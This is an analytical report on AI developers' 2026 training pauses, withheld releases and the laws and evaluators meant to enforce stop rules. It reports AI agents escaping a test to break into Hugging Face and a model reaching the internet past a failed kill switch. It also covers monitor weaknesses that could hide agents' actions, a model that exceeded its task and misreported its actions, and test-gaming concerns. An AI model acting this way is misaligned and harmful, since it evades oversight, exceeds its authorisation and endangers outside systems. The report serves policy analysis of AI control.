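A second pause received more attention. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it restarted on 28 August.

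In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) writes that OpenAI paused its "frontier training efforts", which is broader than what the company announced. OpenAI's post mentions a pause in RL training but not in pretraining. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. She calls this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. It may have been the first pause in training, but OpenAI had already paused the use of its long-running model.

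OpenAI's post attributes the two-week pause to the break-in and to early signs that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman also said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The break-in may explain the timing of the pause, but OpenAI may have had wider reasons for it.

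### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and it told the public the next day. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

Work that met the requirements could continue. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that some Astra training and evaluations already met them, while "a significant number" of jobs remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the paused jobs included other cyber research as well as work on Astra.

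OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The company started with a limited set of organisations and planned to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. The restriction on hacking lasted. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company kept the model's full abilities for a small group of testers.

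### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI responded with its widest stop of the year, halting RL training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before resuming, and in November it announced Control Room.

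Some AI work had to continue during the stop because OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's own services and in outside software. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool whose maintainers have since released fixed versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred its research systems from the internet and resumed on 1 October.

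The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's carefully worded main finding, that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that would take an agent some effort, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. An easy but visible route may be tolerable if staff can stop the job in time, so the repairs to the shutdown systems mattered as much as the repairs to the barriers.

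OpenAI published this account on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. An agent could have used one to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

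### Two releases held back

On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The concerns were about whether the model stayed within its task and authorisation and accurately reported its actions to the user.

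The release gate worked in this case, since OpenAI tested a model, found it inadequate and withheld it from the public. But as Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out, OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying in scope. Outsiders therefore could not tell how far the model had fallen short, or whether a later version had improved enough.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He cited the delay as an example while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. Meta's framework contains a release gate, but a delay over safety doesn't show that the gate caused it.

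### Anthropic's summer halts and November delays

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

Less than two weeks earlier, on 19 August, Axios had reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a stop like OpenAI's. That position is hard to reconcile with the August post, even though Anthropic's halts were narrower than a pause of RL training on all its latest models.

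The decisions that Amodei announced on 30 November were of another kind. He wrote that the delay to the next model "was not due to any safety or security incidents", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had made four changes:

- It held back the general release of some new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse.
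- It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

Some reports conflated the delay to early training with the holding back of existing models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the release of a finished model. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, and Scripps News, carrying one from CNN, both say the six weeks applied to early training. The difference matters because someone could steal or misuse the held-back models, whereas the next model did not yet exist.

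Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of people from its training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 in all. The company also set up restricted computing environments to protect its most sensitive weights. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

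Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts only some uses of a new model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise in full. For "the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use the new model for research on improving future ones, except for safety research. It can go on using its previous model for everything. The wait also runs alongside testing, so if a new model would spend 10 days in tests before staff could use it anyway, the rule adds only four days.

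Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, thought the 14-day wait was far too short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become dangerously capable. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for legislation would add 360 to 540. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment and said that Anthropic might lengthen it. He argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

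### The record in one table

| Stop | Trigger | Rule cited | What stopped | What continued | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed 20 July | Unauthorised actions in internal use | None | Staff access to the model | OpenAI described no wider halt | Unclear | New tests, alignment training and a new monitor |
| OpenAI's research jobs, July | Hugging Face break-in | None | Inference for jobs that could run code or use internet tools | Unclear | Varied by job | Review of each job under new controls |
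| OpenAI's RL training, announced 18 August | The break-in and the first evidence on Astra | None that required it | RL on the latest models intended for release | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks | Stronger research environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest RL run, on hold by 18 August | The same | None that required it | That run | Smaller runs | Until 28 August | OpenAI sought evidence from smaller runs |
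| Astra, 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability | Preparedness Framework | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Varied by job | Moving each job to a more secure system |
| Anthropic's tests and training, summer | Apparently the breaches during its evaluations | None known | External cyber evaluations, higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Unclear |
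| OpenAI's frontier models, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | None known | RL training, evaluation and internal use | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days | Attack tests, repairs, a bar on internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Internal safety tests | An undefined "bar" | Public release | Unclear | Open-ended | No condition published |
| Meta's Muse, disclosed September | Safety and security concerns | None known | Launch | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
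| Anthropic's new models, announced 30 November | Misuse classifiers below Anthropic's standard | None | General release of some models | Models already on sale | Open-ended | Better classifiers |
| One Anthropic frontier model, announced 30 November | Need for more testing and monitoring | None | Full internal deployment | Limited internal use | Unclear | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic's next model, announced 30 November | Managers' decision to improve safety first | None | Pretraining | Smaller research, safety work | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
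| Anthropic's waiting period, announced 30 November | End of training of a model that advances the frontier | The new waiting rule | Use of that model in capabilities research | Safety research, use of older models | 14 days | The calendar |

The table leaves out the June suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because classifying a stop requires firm evidence of who ordered it and why.

### What set off the stops

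Of the 13 stops in the table, only the partial pause of Astra resulted directly from a threshold that the company had published in advance. Four followed incidents: the pause of the long-running model, the halt to research jobs in July, Anthropic's summer halts and the September stop. OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra as reasons for its two-week RL pause and the hold on its largest run. Managers used their own judgement to order the remaining six.

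The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to classify. OpenAI compared the model with a standard, and if it set that standard before it saw the results, the decision was closer to a threshold than to a judgement. The standard isn't published, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it did. Companies can also stop quietly, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, so there were probably more short internal stops than are publicly known.

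The large share of incidents reflects the frameworks' focus on ability. OpenAI stopped work because models acted without permission, which a model can do without reaching any ability threshold. A stop rule for internal work therefore needs both behaviour and ability triggers. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a behaviour trigger, but in September the company went much further than that rule and stopped all its most capable models.

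The cause of a stop also affected how it ended. After an incident, engineers had something specific to repair and could test the repair by replaying the incident or attacking the system. Stops based on judgement mostly end when managers are satisfied. Anthropic's waiting period is the exception, because Anthropic set its trigger, scope and end date in advance. But the company does not have to show anything before the new model starts work on its successor.

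Thresholds may have had a significant effect even if they caused few stops. A company that prepares its safeguards early may reach a threshold without having to stop, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 in 2025.

### Did OpenAI follow its Critical clause?

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's rule that it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the rule began to apply and what counts as a standard.

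| Reading of the rule | When it applied | What it required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt is enough | 7 August | A halt to all further development until a Critical standard existed | Paused only work below its new security requirements |
| Only a confirmed rating counts | 1 September | The same halt, unless a standard already existed | Had 25 days to prepare, and began the release two days later |
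| Safeguards during development | From either date | Enough protection for any work that continued | Limited Astra work to jobs that met the requirements |

OpenAI seems to have accepted the strict start date. On 7 August it told Axios that it would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework, in Axios' words (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the framework required a halt. Forlini also describes it as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold.

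OpenAI could reasonably argue that the security requirements it announced on 7 August amounted to a Critical standard. The condition for ending the halt would then have been met on the day the halt began, and OpenAI could have continued any work that complied. But neither of its August posts makes that claim. The 7 August post describes controls that OpenAI was still implementing, and on 18 August the company wrote only that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks. It was also rewriting the framework that should have contained the standard.

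The two-week RL pause applied to OpenAI's "latest models intended for deployment". That description fits Astra, but OpenAI did not name the models. If the pause covered Astra, then Astra's main training stopped for a time, which would help OpenAI's case.

If the halt applies only once an assessment confirms a Critical rating, OpenAI easily complied. By 1 September it had already put Astra's development under stricter controls, so the instruction to halt would have lapsed at once, and everything the company paused in August went beyond its duty. An awkward result of this reading is that a company could train a model for weeks while it suspected Critical ability, before the assessment was finished.

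OpenAI's conduct fits the duty to have safeguards during development better than the instruction to halt. It acted on doubt instead of waiting for proof, disclosed that doubt within a day and separated protected work from unprotected work. But a reader of only the words "halt further development" would have expected all of Astra's training to stop on 7 August, and some continued. OpenAI could also say that it never promised a complete halt, because the instruction appeared in a column of guidelines.

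### What the stops cost

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much its pauses cost. In August OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and in November it wrote that the September stop had come "at a real competitive cost". The only dollar figure is for the investigation of the July break-in, not for a pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing used in that investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting idle researchers and lost progress.

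The larger loss is probably time. Suppose a developer has a three-month lead over its nearest rival. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses totalled 25 days, which would use up 28 per cent of that lead. Six weeks would use up 47 per cent. These are upper limits, because both companies continued other research and would have had to do some of the security work later anyway.

Anthropic's longest delay in 2026 may have been the earlier one for Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In his November essay he referred more generally to "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment".

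Investors did not visibly punish the November announcement. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before the essay. On the morning of 30 November they rose by about 8 per cent, to $98.85. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day. This obliges some funds to buy them, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

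The stops also had benefits. Anthropic reported that the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the company had much to repair before training a more capable model. OpenAI's September tests led to repairs in software that many other organisations use.

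### How outsiders reacted

British academics mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, in comments collected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this". He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He wanted companies to slow deployment while such risks remained but continue the research needed to understand them. He also warned that testing one agent at a time can miss what happens when many interact, because group size can change the outcome.

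Barez thought it "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release, but wanted independent oversight of how they decided. He also warned that if OpenAI trains a model until it does better on the tests it failed, the model may have learned to handle those tests while the cause of the problem remains. He wanted evidence that the improvement holds in other situations too, which matters for any restart. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with its long-running model, which it checked against replays of known failures.

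Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision "one small step on a much larger journey" and complained that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less changes. In August, Axios had similarly noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both delaying or restricting some models but "neither is stopping".

Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely. Zvi grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but writes that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances outsiders can't easily see sometimes compel its choices. This makes it hard to treat a voluntary delay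 as evidence of what the company would do next time.

The Tech Trenches blog doubts that anyone could verify the delay. It says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic and might be able to confirm the dates, although Zvi reports that AI companies have not given such evaluators the full access they promised.

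The same blogger nevertheless believes that Anthropic delayed something. On 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, the company filed a prospectus for its stock market listing. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights. This statement is stronger evidence than the essay because a company can be held legally responsible for a false statement in a prospectus.

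## Laws and outside checks that bind companies to their stop rules

Securities law can punish Anthropic for lying to investors about its delay, but it did not require the delay and cannot force the company to continue it. Laws written for AI can go further by requiring a company to publish a framework and follow it, forbidding it to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, or letting the state order a stop. California relies mainly on the duty to publish, while the European Union has both a duty not to proceed and a power to take a model off the market.

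### Publishing a framework and following it

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes it as the first law in the United States to regulate frontier developers. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Each must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and comply with it. A developer may change its framework but must publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

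A developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment before deploying a model, according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework Compliance Era*. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets each company decide what its stop rule says. A developer must explain how it uses risk assessments in deciding whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company, but the law sets no level of risk at which it must stop. If a company's framework promises to halt training, that promise is legally binding for as long as it stays in the framework, but the law doesn't require companies to make one.

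The fine is also small. Delaying the release in the earlier worked example cost $0.6 billion, 600 times the maximum penalty for one violation. A company that weighed only those two costs would release the model and pay the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states require developers to publish a safety framework and system cards. New York adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours, against California's usual 15 days), a dedicated oversight office and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature dropped that ban from the final law.

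### A duty not to proceed

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how they do so.

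Under the safety chapter, a developer decides whether it may proceed as follows:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. These always include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
2. It analyses each risk with model tests and other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in measurable terms, usually by capability. At least one tier must lie above what the model can already do.
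4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that may fail.
5. It continues developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable.

If a model's risks aren't acceptable, or if the developer can foresee that they soon won't be, the developer must act before it proceeds. It may have to add safeguards, restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it. It then repeats the risk assessment.

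These steps form a nearly complete stop rule, with a trigger, risk treatment, a restart condition and a scope that includes development. The Seoul commitments were similar but had no regulator behind them. The Code shares their main weakness, which is that each developer defines acceptable risk for itself.

By signing the Code, OpenAI agreed not to continue developing a model whose risk is unacceptable. This European commitment is stricter than its Frontier Governance Framework, which explicitly rules out only deploying such a model.

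### A power to order a stop

In August 2026 the European Union gained powers to inspect AI models, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The European Commission has been able to use these powers under the AI Act since 2 August. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds serious problems, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

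A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, that is up to $1.2 billion, twice the cost of the delay in the worked decision. But the power to restrict or withdraw a model applies only to the European market, so a company could keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. The Act also does not expressly let the Commission halt a training run.

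In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Their House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

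The secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser measure after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be a model that:

- interferes with an instruction to shut it down
- hides its actions from a monitoring system
- pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend
- does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage.

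The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, and the department would check that it had obeyed. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the secretary considered the request. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, or up to $600 million after 30 days, so a company would have a financial reason to obey even a very expensive stop.

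The bill has large gaps as a stop rule. The secretary could act only after an incident, so could not block the release of a model that tests had shown to be dangerous. The bill also doesn't specify what a company must show before the secretary lifts an order. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to complete a structured test.

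On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against break-ins of this kind. The timing supports his view, since the agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days and the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident.

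California nearly adopted a shutdown requirement two years earlier. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have barred developers from training a model until they could fully shut it down, including the training itself and every copy under their control. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would use this ability, which amounts to writing a trigger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a working group instead.

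The US government may already have used an older law to delay a model's release. Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports Lieu's statement that the Commerce Department invoked an export law to temporarily block the public release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Lieu made the statement while arguing for his own bill. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to deciding which safeguards would make a release safe.

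### Whether liability makes frameworks weaker

A company that is liable for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will one day break a promise it is considering adding. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, which a large company can ignore. A fine of $1.2 billion raises the expected penalty to $120 million, and the company's lawyers will probably advise against making the promise. Larger fines therefore work best when the law also sets minimum requirements that a company can't remove from its framework.

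Thierer makes a related argument in Reason. He expects a legal requirement to become a "lowest common denominator" that companies meet instead of competing on safety. Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), written before either state law existed, described companies' early commitments as first attempts that they should try out and keep improving. It warned that regulating too early, or even pressing companies to follow voluntary standards too early, could obstruct this progress. Companies also have less reason to publish early commitments if they can be sued over them.

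The best evidence of this effect is that companies have put their legal promises in separate documents from their other promises. According to Zvi, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". OpenAI similarly published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in May 2026, but kept its instruction to halt development of a Critical model only in the Preparedness Framework.

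There is also evidence that the law made frameworks broader. OpenAI's newer document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, for which the Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical levels. Meta widened the trigger for its critical band three months after SB 53 took effect, but it also deleted the words "we will stop development".

Within two months of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on its competitors. The timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change, because Anthropic gave other reasons and had loosened parts of its policy before the law existed. So far, the law appears to have encouraged companies to move their strictest promises into documents that are harder to enforce, rather than abandon them. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that ignores what it says in those documents still takes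 a legal risk.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework. Midas said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required.

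OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both High hacking ability and the ability to work autonomously for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

Midas has the better reading of the text, because the line that sets the requirement mentions only cybersecurity. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that cannot work alone for long is less likely to escape supervision. But if a company can explain afterwards what it meant to promise, a law that enforces its promises leaves it a lot of freedom. The requirement also applies before "large-scale internal deployment", and outsiders don't know how widely OpenAI's staff used the model.

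The complaint would have been harder to make a few months later, after OpenAI published a separate legal framework without this requirement. Midas based its next allegations on that framework. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), relaying a Fortune report, reports that OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a risk tier in four areas. Midas found no published tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, its full release or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it complies with the law. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no separate rating for loss of control.

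Midas can publish an allegation, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Outsiders also have trouble getting the facts. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, experts asked whether the models involved had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Midas's founder thought "a plain reading" of the framework showed they had. OpenAI did not answer the question directly.

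### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, and neither is a direct claim for penalties under SB 53.

| Claim | Duty that California says OpenAI broke | What OpenAI allegedly did |
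|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Not to use unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission |
| Public nuisance | Not to create an unreasonable danger to a community or many people | Developed, trained and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards |

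Neither the nuisance claim nor the claim about misleading the public depends on showing that OpenAI ignored a particular stop rule. The nuisance claim would apply even to a company that had never published a framework, so writing a weaker one would not protect a company from it. Under the second claim, however, a company that makes strong public promises about safety gives the state more statements to test against its conduct.

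Bonta called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He described it as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK clarifies that these are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks.

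OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Similar failures at other companies may make OpenAI's conduct look less unusual, but they don't show that its testing was safe. No court has ruled on either claim.

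California is seeking $2,500 from OpenAI for each violation. The total would be $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, but $2.5 billion if it counted one misleading statement to each of a million customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The request for a court order matters more for stop rules. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If a judge required these before further testing, OpenAI would have a restart condition it couldn't rewrite. But courts usually take months or years to reach a final decision, and California filed this suit four months after the break-in.

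### Evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

In September, Amodei and Altman had already gone further than an audit by pledging to give evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express, evaluators under Amodei's plan would report incidents and check whether a company follows its own safety commitments. They could then verify whether a stop had taken place.

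OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It linked them to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi collected the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months |
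| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators get some access that outsiders rarely have, including unreleased models, training data and conversations with researchers. Under publication terms that Apollo negotiated, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

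Even so, thezvi is right that this falls short of the pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, they can talk only to certain staff, and none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. METR had asked to study internal incidents. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat that made it easy for the company to hide things. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the break-in and know what access it required, though they may resent their former employer. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality.

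METR has reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic announced the training delay a few weeks later but did not say that the estimate had led to it.

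None of these arrangements includes a veto. An evaluator who finds a serious danger can warn the company and, within the agreed limits, the public. Stopping a release against a company's wishes requires legal power:

| Outsider | Stopping a release | Stopping training |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, within the EU | No express power |
| California's attorney general | Only by persuading a court | Only by persuading a court |
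| US Commerce Department | Apparently did so once, under an export law | No known case |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Only after an incident, if Congress passes the Kill Switch bill | Not mentioned in the bill |
| Evaluators and auditors | No | No |

### What Amodei wants the law to require

In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing and for the government to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). When audits are voluntary, a company can choose a lenient auditor. To address this, Anthropic's proposal that month called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and a system for rating and assigning them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

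His essay of 30 November goes further on training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before general release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or outside organisations it licenses, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use under a clear procedure.
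- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that had reached a given level of ability without matching safety and security.

This design would give the power to say no to an agency separate from the company that wants to continue, as a clinical hold does. Amodei has not yet said how much risk is unacceptable or which safeguards would match a given ability. Without both answers, the agency could not use its power predictably.

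An agency with the power to block a model would also need people who can test models. In a critique of a similar proposal from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that the necessary evaluation methods and a body of certified assessors do not yet exist and would take years to build. Lawmakers could therefore give an agency this power before it is able to judge when to use it.

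Amodei, as Zvi quotes him, says a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and a company that complied with it should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Congress is divided on whether states should be able to go further than federal law. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, was introduced with a ban on states adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a version that would keep state laws that protect people better, but the bill text for that version had not appeared a week later.

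The waiting period requires less judgement than the rest of the plan, because an agency can check whether enough days have passed without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. The agency could also extend the wait in response to what testers found during those 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period gives no outsider the power to extend it.
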